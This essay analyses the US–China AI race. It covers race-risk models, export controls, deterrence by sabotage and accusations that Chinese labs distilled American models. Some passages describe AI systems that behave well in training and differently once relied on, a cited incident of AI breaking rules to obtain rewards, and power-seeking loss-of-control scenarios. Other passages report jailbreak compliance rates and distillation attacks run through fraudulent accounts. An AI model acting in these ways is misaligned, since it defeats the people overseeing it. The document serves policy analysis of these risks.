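A company can delay a release to fix a dangerous fault if it is far ahead, but may not dare to if a rival is only a week behind. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to countries. If Chinese companies catch up, it expects American ones to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies take fewer precautions, so the world would be less safe if they set the pace. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but CAISI ran the model comparison.

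The Trump administration wants a lead in AI partly because it gives early warning of dangers. AGORA's text of the strategy describes the dangers in American models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, and directs CAISI to test for them. On 20 November 2026, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to Lawder and Chiacu. Neither early warning nor this defence requires anyone to slow AI development.

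An American company may have a domestic rival only weeks behind it, so a national lead over China does not by itself give the company time to work on safety. American companies can use that lead for safety only if a law or an agreement makes them all slow down. Amodei has called for such a law, which the administration opposes.

Leaders may also refuse to use a lead to slow down for safety. Superville and Tang report that when a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He thought winning would itself help address the risks. A government that treats every lost month as a defeat will not use a longer lead for safety either. Supporters of this argument would need to say in advance how long a lead is enough and how they would use any time beyond that.

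Parrack's estimate of compute is a partial answer. If America's real advantage is its stock of chips, it can pause and then make up for the delay, so it may lose little or no speed overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar case for ordinary safety rules, putting their effect on the race at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

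Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single national project while American companies kept theirs apart. Mahmood thinks Beijing could do this, but he cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own only a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Ownership figures leave out rented chips and may miss smuggled ones, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, pooling is unlikely to give China more computing power than the largest American companies, provided the export controls hold. If the controls fail during a slowdown, the United States could lose both its months-long lead and its advantage in chips.

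How much a lead helps with safety also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Lifland expects making AI safe to take more time than the American lead allows, so he would reverse the usual order of building up a lead before negotiating. The United States would first pause to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if China insisted on racing, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. The lead would serve as insurance in case the talks failed.

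### What could China gain from talks?

Some supporters of dominance fear that China would use safety talks to learn American secrets. Mahmood's testimony gives them reason to worry about espionage, though it concerns theft rather than diplomacy. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he took more than 2,000 pages of documents about Google's AI technology. Mahmood also notes that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese scientist who attended a technical meeting in good faith might have to report everything to Beijing.

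The cases Mahmood describes also show that China has other ways to learn about American AI. Spies, hackers and distillation can give it far more than a discussion among officials, and cancelling the discussion would stop none of them. Officials can also choose what to share. They can warn of an incident without explaining how a model works, and they can withhold any test that would reveal too much. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak reason to avoid all meetings, though it is a good reason to prepare for them carefully.

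The second fear is that China would demand chips in return for its cooperation. People who think the American lead depends on chips would consider this a very bad trade. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei had defended export controls on chips in an essay after DeepSeek's cheap models led many people to doubt them. He told ChinaTalk that the doubters had misunderstood how the technology was developing, because costs were already falling steadily across the industry.

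So far, the talks have not led to looser controls on China. The Commerce Department extended the controls to rented overseas computing three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu report that Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy. Beijing may care less about buying such chips than American critics assume, although it could still want better ones.

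The pressure to loosen chip controls could grow later. Bessent discusses AI with China alongside tariffs, farm exports and investment, and in a large negotiation a president may trade a concession on chips for something unrelated to AI. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. Keeping safety talks separate from trade talks would reduce this danger, as would a law preventing the president from loosening the controls alone.

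### Would China keep its promises?

Many supporters of dominance expect China to sign an agreement and secretly break it. The American government would find cheating harder, because journalists, courts, Congress and the companies' own staff could expose it. An agreement with equal terms would then, in practice, bind only the United States. Supporters who expect this can point to China's record, including the hacking Mahmood describes, in which a state-backed group called Salt Typhoon broke into American broadband providers to spy on politicians and intelligence agencies.

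This is a serious objection to any limit on AI development. Anthropic shares the concern, although it wants the option of a slowdown. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thinks a meaningful pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to confirm that the others had stopped.

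How much trust an agreement requires depends on its terms. Let *B* be what the United States gains if both countries comply, *C* what it loses if it alone complies, and *p* the probability that China complies. Signing is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the loss from China cheating on a training limit were nine times the gain from mutual compliance, the United States should sign only if it is more than 90 percent confident that China will comply. For a channel for reporting AI incidents, anything above 10 percent would be enough if the loss were only a ninth of the gain. Verification reduces *C* by exposing violations early, and it also makes China more likely to comply.

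A government may also keep an agreement because breaking it would harm its own interests. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's article that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. He adds that rival states have cooperated on nuclear proliferation and the ozone layer. Self-interest is a good reason to expect China to help stop terrorists from using AI, but a weaker reason to expect it to forgo a military advantage it believes it could hide.

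China also has reason to doubt American commitments. Garekar notes that Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether the next president would keep Trump's promises.

### Which arguments rule out cooperation?

None of the five arguments rules out an incident channel. Trump and Xi agreed on one in September 2026, when Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his November speech, Bessent endorsed sharing testing practices but warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

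The fear of leaks is a reason not to share sensitive methods, and the fear of losing the chip controls is a reason not to trade chips for promises. Distrust of China rules out limits that nobody can verify, but it would be a much weaker objection if verification worked. Concern for freedom is compatible with agreements against shared dangers, since keeping a terrorist from building a biological weapon does not give either government more power over its citizens. It conflicts with cooperation mainly when an agreement would let China catch up with the United States.

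The belief that a short lead in AI could settle the contest for good comes closest to ruling out limits altogether, because a country that is certain to win has little reason to stop. But a country that might lose has a strong reason to accept limits on both sides, and a lead of a few months is dangerous to rely on if a few months could decide the outcome. The belief therefore favours racing only for someone who is also confident that the United States will stay ahead and keep control of what it builds.

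People who want to negotiate from strength have to decide when they are strong enough. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the US waited until then, no agreement would cover the most capable models built up to that point, and China might refuse terms that kept it in second place. IFP, a Washington think tank, avoids this decision by recommending that the US maintain its lead and work with China at the same time. Its proposals for maintaining the lead include more data centres. It also wants the government to use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

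## Why do others seek joint safety agreements?

Supporters of safety agreements argue that a lead over China does not protect the United States from some of the worst dangers of AI, and that racing to extend the lead can increase those dangers. Few of them want the United States to give up its lead.

### Dangers that a lead cannot keep out

An attacker can use a Chinese model against the United States or an American model against China. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer argue that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe anywhere, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or an autonomous cyberattack on a power grid or hospital. Export controls offer little protection against such attacks because an attacker only has to run an existing model, not train a new one.

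Knight and Singer worry most about Chinese models. They cite US government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. The United States cannot stop an attacker abroad from downloading such a model, so it has a selfish reason to want Chinese companies to test their models properly.

The main objection is that advice on making models safer could also help China make them more capable. Knight and Singer answer that the two countries can share how they look for dangers without sharing what they find. For example, to test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, scientists can give people with different levels of training a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, then compare those who have the model's help with those who have only the published literature. The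 governments could exchange advice on laboratory security and on choosing the harmless task, but each would keep secret how its experts got help from the model.

Knight and Singer would also discuss content filters and usage restrictions, which are separate from the model, but nothing that requires access to the model's inner workings. Such filters do little for open-weight models, since users can run the models without them. Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so sharing testing methods would probably achieve more for them, because a company that finds a dangerous ability before release can still withhold the weights.

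Some evidence suggests that China will adopt safety rules under outside pressure. Knight and Singer point to He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer present this as a model for AI. But China gave up little by imposing the ban, since edited babies offered no military advantage that a rival was about to seize. The case suggests that China might accept rules against bioterrorism, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would limit its best AI models.

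The United States and China also cannot remove these dangers alone. Singer (2026) concedes in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global. He expects the two countries to lay the foundation for everyone else. That is plausible for testing frontier models, because the two countries dominate the field, but less so for securing laboratories, which many other countries also have.

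### What use is a lead if nobody can control the system?

The country that wins a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, could lose control of what it has built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why developers might not foresee this. Training rewards a system for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently once people rely on it. It could do great harm just by using resources that people need, even if it had no hostility toward them.

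Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules to obtain rewards. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The danger is hard to dismiss as a fringe concern, although the survey records opinions and these researchers had no superintelligent system to study.

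The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not depend on how likely a loss of control is. It starts from race supporters' own belief that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat every other military, including nuclear-armed ones. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so losing control of it would be disastrous for its owner.

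If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a loss of control is also more likely. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because other countries would keep up with gradual improvement. A sudden leap would leave developers very little time to find out whether their old methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. A government racing in secret would have little time to design checks on their power.

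This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the prize is so great, but it has less force against people who expect a long economic and military contest without a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit and say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

The harder objection is that China might build superintelligence anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. But an agreement could reverse that decision by reducing the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent. The United States would also hold back if it considered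 extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, provided China could control its own system.

### How does rivalry lead both sides to cut corners?

A developer that fears losing the race may skip precautions, and its rival may then do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this. The model helps explain why two countries that both fear a disaster might still run a large risk of causing one.

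In the two-team version, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the higher score builds the AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

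Now let both teams know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the rival, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

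*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is *s* = *d*/*e*, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows why the leader stops at a safety level of 0.4. At that level, the rival gets 0.2 by letting the leader win and slightly less than 0.2 by undercutting it. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the rival would get 0.3 by letting the leader win but almost 0.4 by undercutting it, so the rival would undercut the leader and win.

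Both camps can find support in these results. When enmity is at its maximum, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.5, which supporters of dominance can cite. Supporters of agreements can point out that halving enmity instead, with the lead still at 0.2, reduces the risk to 0.6. Because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity (*d*/*e*), doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, until the leader reaches complete safety.

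A policy can change both the lead and enmity at once. Suppose export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The ratio of lead to enmity would still be 0.4, so the risk would still be 0.6. Anyone who uses the model to defend the controls has to show that they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. The same test applies to an agreement that improves relations but lets China catch up.

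Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually mean more danger. They assigned capabilities at random because nobody knows how strong each team will be. When enmity is at its maximum, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and teams know each other's strength, their formula gives an average risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. An agreement between governments would therefore leave some of the danger unless it also restrained the race among American companies, although those companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to China.

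### When is it dangerous to know a rival's strength?

Armstrong and colleagues found that learning more about a rival can make a race more dangerous, although governments often assume it will calm them down. They compared teams that knew neither side's capability, teams that knew only their own, and teams that knew both. The table shows the average risks their formulas give for two teams. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, so a higher *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

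| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If they already know their own, learning their rival's increases the risk in the first row and reduces it in the second. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close. As capability becomes more important, it becomes much rarer for both teams to be weak than for them to be close, so knowing both capabilities becomes more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

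The model leaves out luck, since the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this by giving the weaker team some chance. If the teams' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the side with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the result approaches the earlier *d*/*e*, where *e* is enmity.

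Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, the level at which a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer, mainly because a team that is far behind gives up instead of gambling.

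Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated the number of its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. In the second case, accurate information sped up the race. The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to launch their own four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not claim to have tested it.

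A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides still published important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily and kept its work secret. AI may follow the same course if companies become confident that they know how to build superintelligence. Published model scores would then encourage more corner-cutting than they do now, especially if they showed the two countries close together.

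This does not make every exchange of information risky. The models are about knowing how capable a rival is, and a government can report an accident or explain its safety tests without revealing its capabilities.

### What do the race models leave out?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a bitterly hated rival, but many people would disagree if the disaster were human extinction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be far worse than losing, and give each country a choice between racing and pausing. Based on surveys of experts, they assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a country that races wins.

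The results depend on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. In one of their cases, the countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races while the other pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning. Under their formulas, a country whose rival pauses should pause too once a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If its rival races, it should pause only once a catastrophe would be 8.9 times as bad.

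Between those thresholds, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. An agreement could then change the outcome without changing what either government wants. If the loser received 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make a joint pause easier to reach.

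The same formulas show why pausing alone may fail. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The leader then does best to pause, but the other country does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If the United States paused first and negotiated afterwards, as Lifland wants, China would follow only if it feared a catastrophe enough or if the negotiations changed its incentives.

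Katzke and Futerman think the US and China would each already match the other's choice to race or hold back. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with hypothetical payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

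This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would have to be 50 percent sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer a low payoff because they expect war, a loss of control or the end of democracy to spoil its victory. Someone who considers those dangers remote will choose a higher number and reach the opposite conclusion.

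Both papers on pausing face the objection that China could cheat. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification need not be perfect if both sides fear a race, and that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. The second point is weak. American companies now develop their most powerful models as commercial products, in data centres that may look the same whatever they are training, so a satellite photograph can show that a site exists but not what its chips are doing.

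The early model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their own model so that the loser's carelessness matters too, as it would if both countries ran dangerous experiments along the way. Both then take fewer precautions, because a country's caution slows only itself and the other's recklessness may cause a disaster anyway. This is a good reason to exchange safety methods even with a country that is behind.

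A longer lead may not always reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But between bitter enemies, a wider gap may raise the risk, because a country that expects to lose everything has little reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford's work on capability gaps found this pattern.

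Other omissions are harder to correct with a formula. Roussel and colleagues point out that the countries in their model make a single choice, whereas real governments can change course, and that leaders may care more about the next election than about the distant future. The race also ends when one country succeeds, although the loser might continue and build a dangerous system of its own. The models assume that precautions only slow development, but carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident. No one knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a value of *d*. The models can help identify which changes reduce danger, but their percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China.

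### Could a bid for dominance start a war?

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American attempt to build superintelligence first would give China a reason to attack. Each country is safe from the other largely because it could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. If China believed an American system would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it might try to stop the project while it still could. It could begin with cyberattacks, or strike data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small.

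Better security would not remove this danger, because China has more reason to use force if its spies cannot steal the project's results. If they can steal them, the United States gains no decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around the problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it. The United States might hide the project, but its size would make that difficult. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the two countries would be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

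Rendall and colleagues also fear war but give several reasons to doubt that a government would start one over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not end the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. But leaders could change their minds quickly if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a smaller shift in power than the one supporters of a race expect. Rendall and colleagues add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might already end up fighting.

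The leader could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses whether a country with powerful AI could commit itself not to trample on others, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems have to follow. Current training methods sometimes fail to make systems follow such rules, and other countries would need a way to check that the rules were there. An incident channel would help less with this fear than with most others, because it could prevent a misunderstanding about an accident but China would still have reason to worry about a project that worked as intended.

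### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a third approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect countries to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and they want to turn this expectation into a stable form of deterrence. A government that knew its project would fail might not start it, or might agree to pursue it under supervision.

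*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how countries could deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They would watch each other's projects and say which activities they would not tolerate. If a rival went ahead, they would escalate gradually, giving it time to stop before they did serious damage. Sabotage would be feasible because large data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a few suppliers make the equipment everyone needs. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM would not rely on retaliation, because sabotage would stop the project itself, and so it could deter even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

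They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. This could give one country an overwhelming lead, and it could also cause a loss of control. But it may be difficult to tell when a country has crossed this red line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new models. A company could move from assisted to autonomous research over many months, and nobody outside it would know when it had crossed the line.

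Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, whereas a government that relied on spies to track a rival's AI research could attack too early or discover the danger too late.

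The plan depends on a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time, according to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The institute's David Abecassis warned that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that countries could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would be safer but would also prohibit more of the work that companies want to do.

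Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it would force the country to spend money on protection and might persuade it to choose less dangerous research methods. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that MAIM might only slow a determined government down.

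*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether such drastic threats are needed when China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that autonomous research by AI could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. Both positions depend on a prediction about how quickly AI will improve itself, as does the debate over whether a short American lead could become decisive.

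The most worrying objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their plan, and that clear warnings would reduce it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation, but that deterrence gives researchers more time to make AI safe. They do not expect deterrence to last, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what countries can build and what their rivals can stop.

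MAIM would also require a great deal from the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to dominate. Supporters of the American lead want much stronger security, partly to stop China from stealing model weights. The two aims do not always conflict, because some measures against theft would not prevent a physical attack on a data centre. But most presidents would find it hard to defend leaving the country's most valuable data centres open to Chinese sabotage.

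Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead governments to accept agreements they would otherwise reject. A country that could not stop its rivals from threatening its data centres might prefer to let in inspectors, especially if it could inspect theirs in return. Both governments would have to believe that inspection would protect them better than secrecy. If they decided secrecy was safer, they would hide and fortify their projects, and each would have to guess how close the other was to superintelligence.

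## Did Chinese labs copy American models?

American companies and US officials have accused at least eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. Several of these developers almost certainly collected answers from American models on a large scale. But most of the evidence comes from the accusers, who can see what a Chinese company asked their models more clearly than what it did with the answers. It is even less clear whether anyone broke the law.

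### How does distillation work?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains. They trained a "student" model to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities, not only its top choice. For a language model, the student's error at each step, called its loss, is

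*L* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. Training adjusts the student to make the loss smaller.

Suppose a sentence begins "The patient thanked the", and the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60 percent, "nurse" 30 and "surgeon" 10. The loss is smallest when the student gives the same three probabilities. The student therefore learns that "doctor" is the most likely word and that "nurse" is three times as likely as "surgeon".

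Commercial services usually return only text, so a customer sees the word "doctor" but not the 60 percent. A developer in this position collects a great many questions and answers, then trains the student to reproduce the answers. If *x* is the question and *yₜ* is token number *t* of the answer, the loss for one answer is

*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

The student learns less from one answer than from the full probabilities, because training on that answer counts "doctor" as right and "nurse" as wrong. But over many answers the teacher will output "nurse" about 30 percent of the time, and the average loss will approach the one in the first formula. So a developer can make up for the missing probabilities by sending more requests.

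Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. These traces are especially useful for training another model because they show the method as well as the result. American companies therefore hide or summarise their models' traces, and several of the accusations concern attempts to recover them.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the student never imitates the teacher's text, the two models may sound nothing alike.

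None of these methods gives the developer the teacher model's weights. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. Unlike someone who stole those weights, a developer that distils still has to build and train its own model, although it can speed up or skip some of the work.

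Distillation is also a normal practice in the AI industry. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. According to Toner, the industry largely accepts this as long as the researchers are not building a competing product.

### The accusations up to June 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap R1 model was alarming American investors. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish the evidence.

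In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' China committee that it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American frontier models, partly by "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. These claims would be direct evidence if OpenAI's records support them, but only OpenAI can see the records. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and was urging the same committee to support American-led AI.

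Anthropic gave much more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 percent. Google had also disclosed an attempt to distill Gemini, which involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

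Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It said the three developers had got around this ban through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and mix many customers' requests, making it hard to tell who sent a particular one. To identify the senders, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

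Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Such matches are much stronger evidence than a Chinese internet address, which anyone can rent. Anthropic also said that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic published neither the names nor the data, so outsiders can judge only whether its account is plausible.

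Anthropic had a political as well as a commercial interest in the accusation, because it supports export controls and Chinese progress had led many people to doubt them. Anthropic replied that this progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that distilling at such a scale itself required advanced chips.

The White House made its own accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no company and published no data. The State Department soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable described in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so it is unclear how much the government had found out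 for itself.

The White House memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the summit as a chance to press for economic concessions. An administration preparing for such talks has reason to publicise a grievance, although the grievance may still be genuine.

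In June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, saying that people affiliated with the company and its Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. They had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says they were mainly after Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out long tasks on its own.

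Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the accusation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company could defend its lead against Chinese competitors. The accusation supported Anthropic's request for government help, but it also carried a commercial risk, because Anthropic was telling investors that rivals could copy some of what they would be paying for.

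### The accusations of September 2026

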